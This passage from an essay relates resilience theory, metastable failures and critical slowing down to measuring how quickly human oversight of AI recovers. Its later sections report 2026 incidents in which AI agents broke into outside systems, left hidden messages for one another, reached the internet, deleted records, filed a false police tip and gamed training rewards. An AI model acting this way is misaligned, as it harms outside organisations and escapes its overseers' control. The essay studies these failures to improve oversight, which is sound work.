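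Stein also gives a control engineer's reading of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which he calls very simplified. At low power the reactor was unstable, because steam strengthened the reaction, which then made more steam. Automatic control nevertheless held the power steady at 200 megawatts. To keep it there, the operators had withdrawn all but six to eight of the control rods, although the rules required at least thirty to remain in the reactor. When a turbine test made steam build up, the controller inserted every bank of rods available to it at full speed. The rods acted too weakly and too slowly to stop the power from rising to an estimated hundred times the reactor's rating. For several minutes before that, the control system would have satisfied anyone who judged it by how well it held its target.

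### When suppressing small disturbances moves the edge

A fast response in the office does not move the edge. Holling described ecosystems in which successful control of small disturbances moved the edge inwards, so good performance in ordinary years helped cause the later collapse.

One example is the savanna of east and south Africa, where wild herds used to graze in intense bursts. Some grasses had deep roots and withstood both grazing and drought, while others grew faster and fed animals better but suffered in dry years. The fast growers gained ground between bursts of grazing and lost it during them, so both groups persisted. Ranchers replaced the bursts with cattle at a steady, moderate density, which gave the fast growers a constant advantage and made the land more productive. But the drought-resistant grasses dwindled, so the soil held less water. A drought that the old mixture would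 have survived could now turn the grassland into shrubland.

The spruce budworm, whose outbreaks Holling used in 1973 to distinguish the two kinds of resilience, is another case. In the 1950s and 1960s, forest managers in eastern Canada sprayed insecticide to suppress it. Fewer trees died, and the pulp industry built more mills. But moderate infestation continued, and a growing share of the forest was mature, partly protected trees that the insect could feed on. Holling judged that this left the region open to a worse outbreak than any before, and that preventing one required ever more vigilance. Spraying also became more expensive as oil prices rose, and the public objected to pesticides. In New Brunswick, the crisis came in the late 1970s, when an inventory showed that the forest could not supply the existing mills. The province then passed a law that reorganised forest licensing and management.

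In the office's terms, both policies kept k high while changing the quantities that set the edge. Losing the drought-resistant grasses resembles a cut in c, because less of the system could act against a drought. A more uniform forest resembles a rise in a, because an outbreak would have more to feed on. The new mills added a different danger, since people had come to depend on continued suppression.

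Holling concluded that ecological resilience falls in such cases "even though engineering resilience might be great", but he reported no return times, so he didn't show that engineering resilience was high. His evidence is a set of case histories without untreated regions for comparison, and the New Brunswick crisis was a shortage of timber, not a shift of the forest into another regime. The savanna supports his argument better because it includes a mechanism. Bursts of grazing kept the drought-resistant grasses in place, so removing the bursts removed the protection. This reasoning justifies tolerating small disturbances only where they maintain something useful. To apply it to AI oversight, one would have to show that dealing with small failures maintains something the team needs in a large one, such as practice.

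Holling also found a counterexample to the idea that tight control always leads to collapse. If it did, birds and mammals should be rare, because warm-blooded animals all regulate their temperature tightly at a level close to lethal. This takes ten times the metabolic energy that cold-blooded animals need. To test his idea, Holling collected published data on the range of internal temperatures that animals can survive. The range is about 40 °C for cold-blooded land animals, whose temperature varies most, about 30 °C for cold-blooded water animals and about 20 °C for warm-blooded animals.

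He took this to confirm that reducing a system's variability "inevitably" makes the regulated part less resilient. Three groups of animals are too few to support "inevitably", and they differ in much besides temperature control. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since an animal that rarely gets too hot or too cold has little need to evolve a wide tolerance. But although a warm-blooded animal has little resilience to a change in its own temperature, it is highly resilient to the weather because it can stay active in both hot and cold surroundings.

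Holling attributed the success of warm-blooded animals to how they regulate their temperature, using five mechanisms that range from evaporative cooling to burning energy for heat. None is especially efficient, but they work over somewhat different, overlapping ranges. The same is true of the about 35 bird species that eat budworm larvae. Some eat moderately at almost any density of larvae, while others eat heavily within a narrow range of densities. In the managed ecosystems, by contrast, agencies relied on a single method and pursued efficiency, which gradually isolated them from the ecosystems they were regulating.

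He contrasted this overlap with the redundancy of engineered devices, though some engineers have moved towards such overlap. Stein explains that identical copies of a controller protect against random breakdowns but share any mistake in their design. The Airbus A320 therefore has four control channels built from two makes of microprocessor, with software that different teams wrote in different programming languages. AI oversight could similarly combine human review with, for example, automatic spending limits and an independent way to cut off access, so that the same overload or error would be unlikely to disable all of them. Adding reviewers of the same kind raises c, but they may all miss the same faults.

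### Overload that outlasts its cause

Distributed systems, in which many computers share the work of running a large service, give a more direct test than forests because engineers can build a copy of a system and push it past its edge. In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) used the term metastable failure for a breakdown that continues after the event that triggered it has ended. Retries are a common reason it continues. When a service slows down, the programs waiting for an answer give up and send their requests again, which adds to the load. In ecological terms, the overload is a second regime, and the retries are the feedback that maintains it. Brooker (2021) objected that the paper overstates its novelty, because such problems are well known in control engineering, health care and operations research. If so, the parallel with saturated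 actuators is more than a coincidence.

Bronson and colleagues call a system vulnerable if it works normally but a large enough shock would leave it stuck in failure. Operators often choose to run systems this way because it is efficient. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database. The cache encourages a load that the database can't handle alone, much as spraying encouraged new pulp mills. *It Is OK to Be Metastable* (Charapko, 2024) argues that avoiding the vulnerable state is sometimes impossible and otherwise requires a lot of spare capacity.

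Huang and colleagues searched public incident reports (over 600, according to Huang's 2022 slides) and found 21 metastable failures. They added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 failures at 11 organisations. Outages most often lasted between four and ten hours, and the longest lasted over three days. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing, metastable failures caused at least four of the fifteen major outages in a decade. The reports often lacked detail, so some classifications are uncertain. Organisations also seldom publish reports on minor failures, so the overall frequency of metastable failures can't be estimated from these counts. Still, the pattern recurs in systems whose operators have good reason to avoid it.

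In one experiment, Huang and colleagues ran a database on three servers under a steady load of about 6,200 requests a second. The client program waited three seconds for an answer and then retried up to four times. When they took away 78% of the main server's processing power for ten seconds, the database recovered shortly afterwards. When they took away 80% for ten seconds, it never recovered. Retries had roughly tripled the number of requests, and the number of successful requests had fallen by about 90%. The database did recover from an 80% cut that lasted nine seconds, and from a ten-second one when the load was 30% lower. An engineer who had seen only the quick recovery from the 78% cut would have had no reason to expect that the database would never recover from an 80% cut.

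Reacting faster can also bring the edge closer here, which it couldn't do in the office. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues varied how long a web service waited before treating a request as failed. A one-second limit detects trouble sooner than a two-second limit, but with the shorter limit, a smaller loss of cached data was enough to cause a lasting failure. An answer that arrives after the limit never gets into the cache, so a service with a short limit keeps its own cache empty. In the office's terms, a quicker reaction would raise both k and a. This could happen in AI oversight if, for example, a monitor restarted any agent that seemed slow and each restart created more work for the monitor.

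Misreading a failure can make the next one worse. After an outage in 2014, AWS engineers thought that servers had given up too early on an overloaded service, and decided to make them keep trying. Huang and colleagues point out that unlimited retries strengthen the feedback, and about a year later, retries of this kind sustained an outage in another AWS database. Spotify's engineers responded to an outage in 2013 by recording more detail about failed requests. When another overload occurred two months later, the extra recording added work to every retry.

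Limiting the feedback can remove the edge altogether. If programs retry each request at most twice, retries can at most triple the load. In Huang and colleagues' model, a service whose normal load is below a third of its capacity will then always recover once the trigger is gone. Without a cap on retries, no load is safe. The office differs because its faults can multiply without limit, so adding reviewers would move its edge outwards but never remove it. A rule limiting how many records an agent could copy from any one source might do more.

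Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that these failures occur when parts that each act to stabilise themselves destabilise one another. They object that most accounts look no further than overload. They simulated a server that can handle 35 requests per step, with a normal load of 30 and retries every four steps. The system recovered from one temporary surge, and its output rose for a while because it had more requests to serve. After an unsafe surge, the backlog grew without limit even though the load had returned to 30.

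The server had spent its time acknowledging retries of requests it had already served. Serving original requests before retries can eliminate the failure without adding capacity. The office's equation omits this possibility because it does not distinguish between faults and includes only the number that reviewers correct. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also report a failure at a large gaming company in which the number of active servers kept oscillating, so looking only for overload would miss some failures of this type.

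An AWS outage in October 2025 shows how long such a failure can outlast its trigger. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the outage began at 11:48 p.m., when a software defect erased the address of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. The system that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each server, which it renews by checking in every few minutes, and AWS can't start new virtual machines on a server without a current lease. The system couldn't complete these checks while the address was missing, and by the time engineers restored it at 2:25 a.m., many leases had expired.

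When the database came back, the manager tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 they began to restrict incoming work and restart parts of the manager, which emptied its queues, and by 5:28 it held all its leases again. The delay had also created a backlog in the system that sends network settings to new machines. Machines that were already running kept running throughout, but launches of new ones did not fully return to normal until 1:50 in the afternoon, more than eleven hours after engineers had repaired the original fault.

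Automatic safeguards made the problem worse. Health checks, which take faulty equipment out of service, tested new machines before their network settings had arrived. The checks alternately failed and passed, so equipment repeatedly left and returned to service, and the extra work slowed the checks themselves. This triggered another safeguard that removed working capacity until engineers turned that safeguard off at 9:36.

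This is a company's own account of one event, and it doesn't give the margin beforehand. But the manager routinely renewed a few leases at a time, and it evidently couldn't renew nearly all of them at once. AWS said it would add tests of the manager's recovery process, limit how much working capacity a failed health check can remove, and make the network system accept less new work as its queue grows. That last change makes little difference when the queue is short, so it would barely affect measurements of how fast the system recovers from small upsets.

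## When does slowing recovery warn that the edge is near?

In the office, recovery from small upsets took half an hour whether the edge was near or far. Many other systems recover more slowly as they approach a tipping point, so in those systems longer recovery times mean that the margin is shrinking. This effect, called critical slowing down, would be a useful warning for oversight, because a team sees small upsets every week, whereas finding the edge by experiment may mean crossing it.

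### An equation in which both measures shrink together

In the system x′ = μ − x², μ is a slow variable that drifts downwards. While μ is positive, x rises between −√μ and √μ and falls above √μ, so √μ is a stable equilibrium. Below −√μ, x falls without limit, so −√μ is the basin edge, at a distance of 2√μ from the equilibrium. The slope of μ − x² is −2x, which equals −2√μ at the equilibrium, so the return rate is also 2√μ.

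| μ | Distance to edge | Return rate | Return time | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.90 |

The equilibrium and the edge merge when μ reaches zero, and below zero the state has no equilibrium to settle into. This kind of tipping point is called a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. Most of the slowing happens as μ gets close to zero. When μ has fallen from 1 to 0.25, the return time has only doubled.

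The last column shows how an observer can detect slowing without pushing the system. Small random knocks disturb any real system, and one that recovers slowly still shows much of the last knock's effect when the observer next measures it, so successive measurements are similar. Lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each measurement and the one before it, equals e^(−rΔ) near the equilibrium, where r is the return rate and Δ is the time between measurements (half a unit in the table). It therefore approaches 1 as the return rate falls to zero. The variance of the measurements also grows, because new knocks arrive before the effects of earlier ones have faded. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, derive both results for this equation.

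The same slowing occurs in other equations. An appendix to *Slow Recovery from Perturbations as a Generic Indicator* (van Nes and Scheffer, 2007) cites a 1984 proof by Wissel and explains the idea behind it. At a tipping point where an equilibrium loses its stability, the equilibrium neither attracts nor repels nearby states, so the return rate is zero. If the system's rule is continuous, the return rate must fall gradually to zero as the system approaches that point. Van Nes and Scheffer compared the return rate with the size of the basin in models of grazing, lake nutrients, water plants and competing species, and called it a remarkably good indicator of ecological resilience.

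### Tests on living populations

The first test of this idea in a living system used cyanobacteria, photosynthetic microbes whose population collapses above a critical light level. In *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012) slightly disturbed a population at various light levels and found that it recovered more slowly the closer the light was to the critical level. The autocorrelation of the population's natural fluctuations also rose. The researchers concluded that randomness makes it impossible to predict when a collapse will come, but suggested that slowing recovery might be used to rank complex systems broadly from resilient to fragile.

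Dai et al. (2012) studied both how yeast populations fluctuated and how well they withstood disturbance. Populations nearer the tipping point were more vulnerable, and their fluctuations were larger and lasted longer. In this experiment, the statistical signs of slowing and the loss of ecological resilience appeared together.

However, slowing recovery does not always mean that a system is heading for collapse. Kefi et al. (2013) found that it also precedes gradual, reversible changes, so it indicates falling stability in general. Van Nes and Scheffer list other harmless or milder causes, such as a steady system starting to cycle, or a threshold beyond which a system only becomes more sensitive.

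### Damaged drones

Machines are a closer parallel to oversight because a controller continually corrects their errors, which can hide damage. In *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2026) cut pieces from the propeller blades of an automatically controlled four-rotor drone. "Loss of control" meant that the drone became unstable, usually by shooting upwards while its rotor speeds swung wildly. It could not fly stably with 30% of a blade missing, and with 15% missing it sometimes lost control during demanding manoeuvres.

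They analysed 247 flights of about a minute each: 50 with intact blades, 105 with 10% damage to one rotor and 92 with 15%. They used the speed of each rotor because it reflects the controller's effort as well as the drone's motion. They thinned the recordings from 1,000 readings a second to 500, subtracted a short moving average to remove slow changes, and calculated the lag-1 autocorrelation over a sliding 0.6-second window. They then took the median for each rotor in each flight.

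With 10% damage, the drone followed almost the same path as an intact one, so its path did not reveal the damage, but its autocorrelation was higher on average. The probability that a randomly chosen rotor from a damaged flight had a higher value than one from an intact flight, called the "probability of superiority", was 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.63). With 15% damage, it was 0.76 (0.72 to 0.80). A value of 0.5 would mean no difference, so autocorrelation clearly shows 10% damage across many flights but would be a poor alarm on any single flight. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis treats the four rotors of one flight as independent.

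Damage to the rear rotors raised the autocorrelation more than damage to the front ones, probably because the battery sat at the back and made the rear rotors work harder. The autocorrelation reflected this difference without anyone having to build it into a model. A second drone, whose controller relied less on sensors that vibration disturbs, could hover with 55% of a blade missing, and its autocorrelation also rose with damage. But in gusts and turbulence, van Beers and colleagues found it hard to tell the effect of 10% damage from that of the wind.

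### A pole on a cart

Damaging a propeller changes several things at once, whereas van Beers, Kim and colleagues changed one thing at a time in simulations (*Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, September 2026). The controller moved a cart to balance a pole upright on it, and the researchers multiplied gravity's pull on the pole by a destabilising factor. They ran 100 simulations at each setting, with random measurement errors.

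| Destabilising factor | Mean error in the pole's angle (radians) | Median lag-1 autocorrelation | Runs in which the pole fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0029 | 0.73 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.0024 | 0.74 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.0028 | 0.79 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 0.0103 | 0.83 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.544 | – | 98% |

As the factor rose from 1 to 2, the error hardly changed, and it was still slightly lower than at 0.5. But the autocorrelation had already risen from 0.74 to 0.79. At 2.5 the error was about four times as large, so anyone watching the pole would also have had a warning, but later than from the autocorrelation. At 3, the pole fell in 98% of runs, after about four and a half seconds on average.

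Another experiment bears more directly on ecological resilience. A pole on a lighter cart topples faster, so the controller has to react faster. But this controller could update its command only fifty times a second, and the motor lagged behind the commands. As the cart's mass dropped from 2 kilograms to 0.2, the autocorrelation rose from 0.71 to 0.79, and the pole fell in one run out of a hundred. At 0.1 kilograms it fell in every run. Without measurement noise, the controller could balance the pole on this lightest cart, even when the pole started some way off balance. The upright position was therefore still stable, but ordinary noise was enough to knock the pole out of its basin. The autocorrelation rose as the margin shrank, before failures became common.

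In real flights reported in the same paper, however, a drone that had lost 14.5% of one rotor's thrust showed no clear rise in autocorrelation while hovering. The rise appeared only when it flew fast figures of eight. With a 21.5% loss, three of five such flights ended in a crash, and the drone shot upwards during the other two. Autocorrelation describes how the system behaves near its present state, and an easy task may not bring it near the states where the damage matters. Measurements taken during an oversight team's quiet week could miss weaknesses for the same reason.

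### Late, false and missing warnings

Another drone study, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (Van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026), tested a forecaster on flight data from four drones, including 91 real losses of control. The forecaster gave warnings up to 0.9 seconds ahead, which is long enough for a drone's controller to act. Autocorrelation alone raised too many false alarms, so the forecaster also compares recent values with those from normal flight.

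These drone and pendulum results all depend on comparison with a reference system. In the blade experiments, Van Beers and colleagues chose their window so that intact drones would score about 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is meaningful only relative to that baseline. If the reference system is already close to its edge, it may fail before the signal changes noticeably. A rise in the signal also doesn't show how far away the edge is or what is causing the trouble.

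Detecting the signal also requires enough data. Van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021), in *No warning for slow transitions*, simulated an overharvested population drifting towards collapse and tested whether its last 2,500 measurements before the collapse showed a significant rise in autocorrelation or variability. About nine runs in ten showed one when the population responded quickly, but only about four in ten did when it responded at a fifth of that speed. In other runs, making the harvest grow eight times faster, which also left fewer measurements before the collapse, reduced the detection rate from 100% to between 60% and 70%. Detection depends on how long the record is compared with the return time. Thirty seconds of data are enough to assess a person's balance, because the body corrects its posture several times a second.

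Measuring the wrong quantity can delay the warning. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen analysed an observed variable that mixes the variable approaching the tipping point with an unrelated fluctuation. Suppose the unrelated fluctuation accounts for nine-tenths of the variance when μ is 1. When μ falls to 0.25, the variance of the variable approaching the tipping point doubles, but the total variance grows by only 10%. An observer who mistook the mixture for that variable would think the tipping point was further away than it is.

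Several of these problems occurred together in a study of honeybees. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) used temperature records from ten hives in northern Italy. Five hives had heavy infestations of a parasitic mite and eventually collapsed. Beekeepers had treated the other five, which survived. Models of bee colonies predict slowing before a collapse, and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, but it often rose in the treated hives too.

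Proverbio and colleagues scored each signal by the probability that a collapsing hive shows a stronger trend than a surviving one. This is the same measure as the drones' probability of superiority, so 0.5 again means chance. Autocorrelation scored 0.48 with daily averages and 0.38 with readings every twenty minutes. A fall in average temperature scored higher, at 0.57 and 0.66 respectively. Ten hives are too few to show that autocorrelation is worse than guessing, but these results give no reason to rely on it.

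The paper suggests several explanations. Hive temperature tracked colony strength only loosely, and the mite infestation may have worsened too quickly for a signal that depends on slow change. The random disturbances were also correlated over time, which raises autocorrelation whether or not recovery is slowing. In the simulated colonies, a year of data never gave a lasting, statistically significant signal at any sampling rate tested, and the signals became detectable only after about 1,600 days. Oversight teams probably face correlated disturbances too, since work tends to arrive in waves.

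Some failures occur without detectable slowing. A sudden fault or a coordinated attack can push a system across an edge that hasn't moved, and van Beers and colleagues exclude such events from their method. A hard limit on capacity can also hide the approach of the edge, as it did in the office. *Dynamic tipping and cyclic folds, in a one-dimensional non-smooth dynamical system* (2023) concludes that slowing also cannot reveal the distance to tipping in a related class of systems, whose rules have a kink at the tipping point.

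Someone who watched larger upsets in the office would still get a warning. When the reviewers were busy, they took more than five hours to absorb five extra faults. Autocorrelation would rise in a record that included many upsets of that size, but not in one that included only single faults.

### One system over time, or two systems compared

Van Nes and Scheffer's claim is compatible with the example of the five species, in which the fastest to recover had the narrowest margin, because the two results come from different comparisons. Van Nes and Scheffer followed one model at a time as its conditions worsened. Van Beers and colleagues likewise compared damaged drones with intact ones under the same controller. But the five species differed in how fast they grew as well as in where their thresholds lay.

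The earlier equation can include a response strength s, which acts like the species' growth rate, so that x′ = s(μ − x²). The distance to the edge is still 2√μ, but the return rate becomes 2s√μ. As long as s is constant, a fall in the return rate means that the edge is closer. But if μ drops from 1 to 0.25 while s rises from 1 to 4, the return rate doubles from 2 to 4 even though the distance to the edge halves from 2 to 1. If only s falls, slower recovery is a false alarm, because the edge is no closer.

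Return speed is therefore a reasonable proxy for margin when one system drifts towards a smooth tipping point and keeps responding with the same strength. It is a poor way to compare two systems, or one system before and after an upgrade. Veraart and colleagues' suggestion of ranking systems from resilient to fragile would thus work only among systems that respond at similar speeds. An AI company that installed a faster monitoring tool would raise s and need a new baseline, which couldn't show whether the edge had moved in the meantime.

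### What oversight would have to record

Nobody appears to have published a test of critical slowing down on human oversight of AI. Chin and colleagues come close to ecological resilience when they aim for systems that can absorb a partial loss of control without catastrophe, but their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure recovery. Programs controlled the drones and the pendulum, so those experiments don't show how people behave when work piles up.

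A test would need a frequent, unbroken record of some quantity that reflects the team's corrective effort, as rotor speed does for a drone. The backlog of uncorrected faults and the number of corrections per hour are plausible choices. The record would also have to include every change to the staff, the tools and the AI models, and analysts would have to remove daily and weekly rhythms from the data. Since a team can count only the faults it notices, the number of unnoticed faults could grow without appearing in the record.

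The invented office illustrates how much data is needed to detect slowing recovery. Suppose the team counts its backlog every fifteen minutes and its return time doubles from half an hour to an hour. The autocorrelation should then rise from about 0.61 to 0.78. The standard approximation for the sampling error of an autocorrelation φ measured n times is √((1 − φ²)/n). By this approximation, the team would need about 140 counts both before and after the change for the difference to reach two standard errors. That is 35 hours of records for each period, if nothing else changes. An organisation with a return time of one week would need 70 weeks for each period, and by then it would probably have replaced the AI models it was overseeing.

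Even a clear rise in autocorrelation would be hard to interpret without a comparison. The beehive study could detect false alarms because it included colonies that survived. For oversight, researchers would need continuous records from many teams under similar strain, including some that later became overwhelmed and some that did not. Incident data alone can't provide these records. It would be easier to start by copying the drone experiments. Researchers could give a review team simulated work, reduce its capacity in steps, and check whether the autocorrelation of its backlog rises before the team can no longer keep up.

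## How could recovery speed be measured for human oversight of AI?

In the equations for the company and the office, people begin correcting a fault as soon as it appears. With real AI agents, weeks or months can pass before anyone notices a fault, so a measured recovery time depends heavily on when timing starts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case in which people, not agents, were at fault. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but by then the access had been open for several weeks.

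### Timing each stage

A protocol for measuring recovery could record five moments in every incident. Onset is the agent's first action outside what its operator has authorised. Detection is when a person or a monitoring program first flags that action. Decision is when someone with the authority to do so orders a response. Containment is when neither the agent nor any copies or accounts it has created can do anything further. Restoration is when everything is back to normal. The intervals between these moments add up to the total recovery time, which is the closest equivalent of return time for a single incident. They differ because return time runs until a deviation has shrunk to 37% of its original size, whereas an incident needs a stated end point.

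The separate intervals show where a response was slow. OpenAI's technical report on an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, provides an example. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability seized control of an internal service that supplied them with software. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The on-call staff traced the activity to the test but advised that it didn't need to stop. The service broke down on 4 July, and after another alert on 5 July, responders found the full extent of the compromise and took the service offline. Containment took nine days, eight of them after the first alert, so a faster alarm could have saved one day at most.

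According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A protocol for measuring recovery speed should therefore record both when the first warning came and when someone recognised that it was correct.

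Containment can also come before detection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the incident only when it reviewed its records in July. In another incident, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that its target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model kept attacking in most reruns. Each incident record should state who or what ended the incident, because an agent stopping on its own is no evidence that people could have stopped it.

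### When an incident is over

Control should count as restored only when the agent has stopped, people have undone its effects, and human authority and monitoring are back in place. The last condition is the easiest to overlook. OpenAI took its compromised service offline on 5 July, then revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they had used and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. If recovery ended when testing resumed, it took eleven days from onset. But agents had been using the service to leave messages for one another since May, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant this was. On 8 July, agents found a new way to leave messages there and began reaching the public internet, which led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

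One safeguard would be to count a recovery only if the same fault does not recur for a set period, such as thirty days, and then to date the recovery to the start of that period. OpenAI's apparent recovery of 7 July would not have counted, because the fault returned within a day.

Some effects are permanent. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A backup can restore deleted records, but nobody can be sure of retrieving every copy of the downloaded data. If the protocol required every effect to be undone, such an incident would stay open forever. If it ignored the copied data, it would wrongly record a full recovery. It would be better to close the incident and record the permanent loss.

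Measurements of recovery should also record the amount of work lost separately from the time taken. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview after finding signs that the model was gaming its rewards. It resumed from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from before the problem, and changed the training environments so that the model wouldn't learn the same habits again. The rollback itself may have taken much more or less than three days. Disaster planners for computer systems make the same distinction between the recovery point, which is how far back the last good copy lies, and the recovery time.

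Large organisations may also recover piecemeal, which would make a single restoration date for the whole company mean little. By 31 August, Anthropic had restarted its internal hacking tests with a new program that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It had also resumed most of the model training it had paused, but some high-risk training environments were still paused pending manual review or an updated version of a similar program.

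### Incident dates from 2026

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for unauthorised access to Australian government websites in June and for its handling of the response. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives more precise dates, taken from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September. Staff checked that inbox once a day, so they first saw the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

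Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the delay as 84 days, but it counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. The delay was 83 days in either country's time. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

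Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, but doesn't name the organisations involved. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) identifies one case from July, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, but that figure doesn't show how long detection took and how long reporting took.

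The table puts these incidents together with the break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests. Question marks stand for unknown dates or times.

| Incident | Onset | Developer detected it | Time to detect | Affected party told | Detection to notice | Contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days | 20 July | 1 day | First measures 20 July |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days | 10 September | At least 29 days | ? |
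| Claude, three test incidents | April onwards | 23–24 July | About 3 months for the earliest | 27 July (two of three organisations) | 3 days | Tests stopped 23 July |
| Claude, a fourth test incident | January | August | 6 to 8 months | By 9 September | ? | ? |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, police tip | July | ? | ? (2 months including notice) | ? | ? | ? |

The table has no column for restoration, which depends partly on repairs inside the affected organisations, most of which Anthropic hasn't named.

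Several entries depend on how terms are defined. The onset for Hugging Face is the day the agents began reaching the internet, and the break-in began on 11 July. If onset were the first message one agent left for others, on 12 May, the incident would have lasted more than two months. "Detected" is just as ambiguous. An internal OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access around 26 May, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected the suspicious activity on its own side.

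Time to notify affects recovery because the affected organisation often has to do the repairs. Services Australia couldn't start fixing the flaw in its portal until it knew about it. Faster detection and faster notice would both have helped in the Medicare case, whereas in Anthropic's cases almost all the delay came before detection.

The detection times are a poor measure of how well routine monitoring works. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, which also led OpenAI to review the older activity where it found the Medicare breach. One event thus prompted most of the discoveries in the table, which might otherwise have come much later. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) objected that nothing in the company's reply to him suggested its own systems would ever have caught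 the incidents. Anthropic had acknowledged that, for most test records, it ran automated reviews after the fact and on only a sample. As a measure of routine monitoring, the April incident is more accurately recorded as "still undetected after about three months".

### Reporting deadlines

Two sets of rules already impose deadlines after AI incidents. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives a company two days to send regulators a first report of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within sixty days of resolving it.

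California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within twenty-four hours.

These deadlines apply to reporting an incident, not to recovering from it. The EU periods start when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and California's fifteen days start when it discovers the incident, so a company that takes eight months to notice something can still report it on time. It can also meet the deadline while the agent is still running. If the EU's five-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August at the latest, 24 days before it emailed Services Australia, but the weeks before it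 noticed the breach would not have counted. SB 53 would probably not have applied, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk.

The EU code asks companies to report the start and end dates of each serious incident, or their best approximations, so regulators could calculate how long incidents last even though the code sets no target. To tell which stage was slow, they would also need the dates of the stages in between.

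### Incidents missing from the average

Suppose the invented office has logged eight incidents. Four ended after 1, 2, 3 and 10 days, and the other four are still open after 6, 15, 20 and 30 days. The completed recoveries average four days. If the ten-day incident were still open, that average would drop to two days, even though the office's performance would be worse.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a study ends while some of its patients are still alive. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with it, treats an unfinished case as censored, meaning that its duration is known only to exceed a certain length. The usual estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, is

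S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ),

where S(t) is the share of incidents still unresolved after time t. The product covers every time up to t at which an incident ended, dᵢ is the number that ended then, and nᵢ is the number that had lasted at least that long and were still under observation. An open incident counts in nᵢ for as long as anyone has followed it.

| Day | Under observation | Ended that day | Share unresolved afterwards |
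|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.47 |

The share of incidents still open falls below half on day 10, so the median recovery time is ten days. Over the first thirty days, an incident stays open for an average of about 16 days, four times what the manager calculated. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only eight incidents, and the standard error of the last figure in the table is about 0.19.

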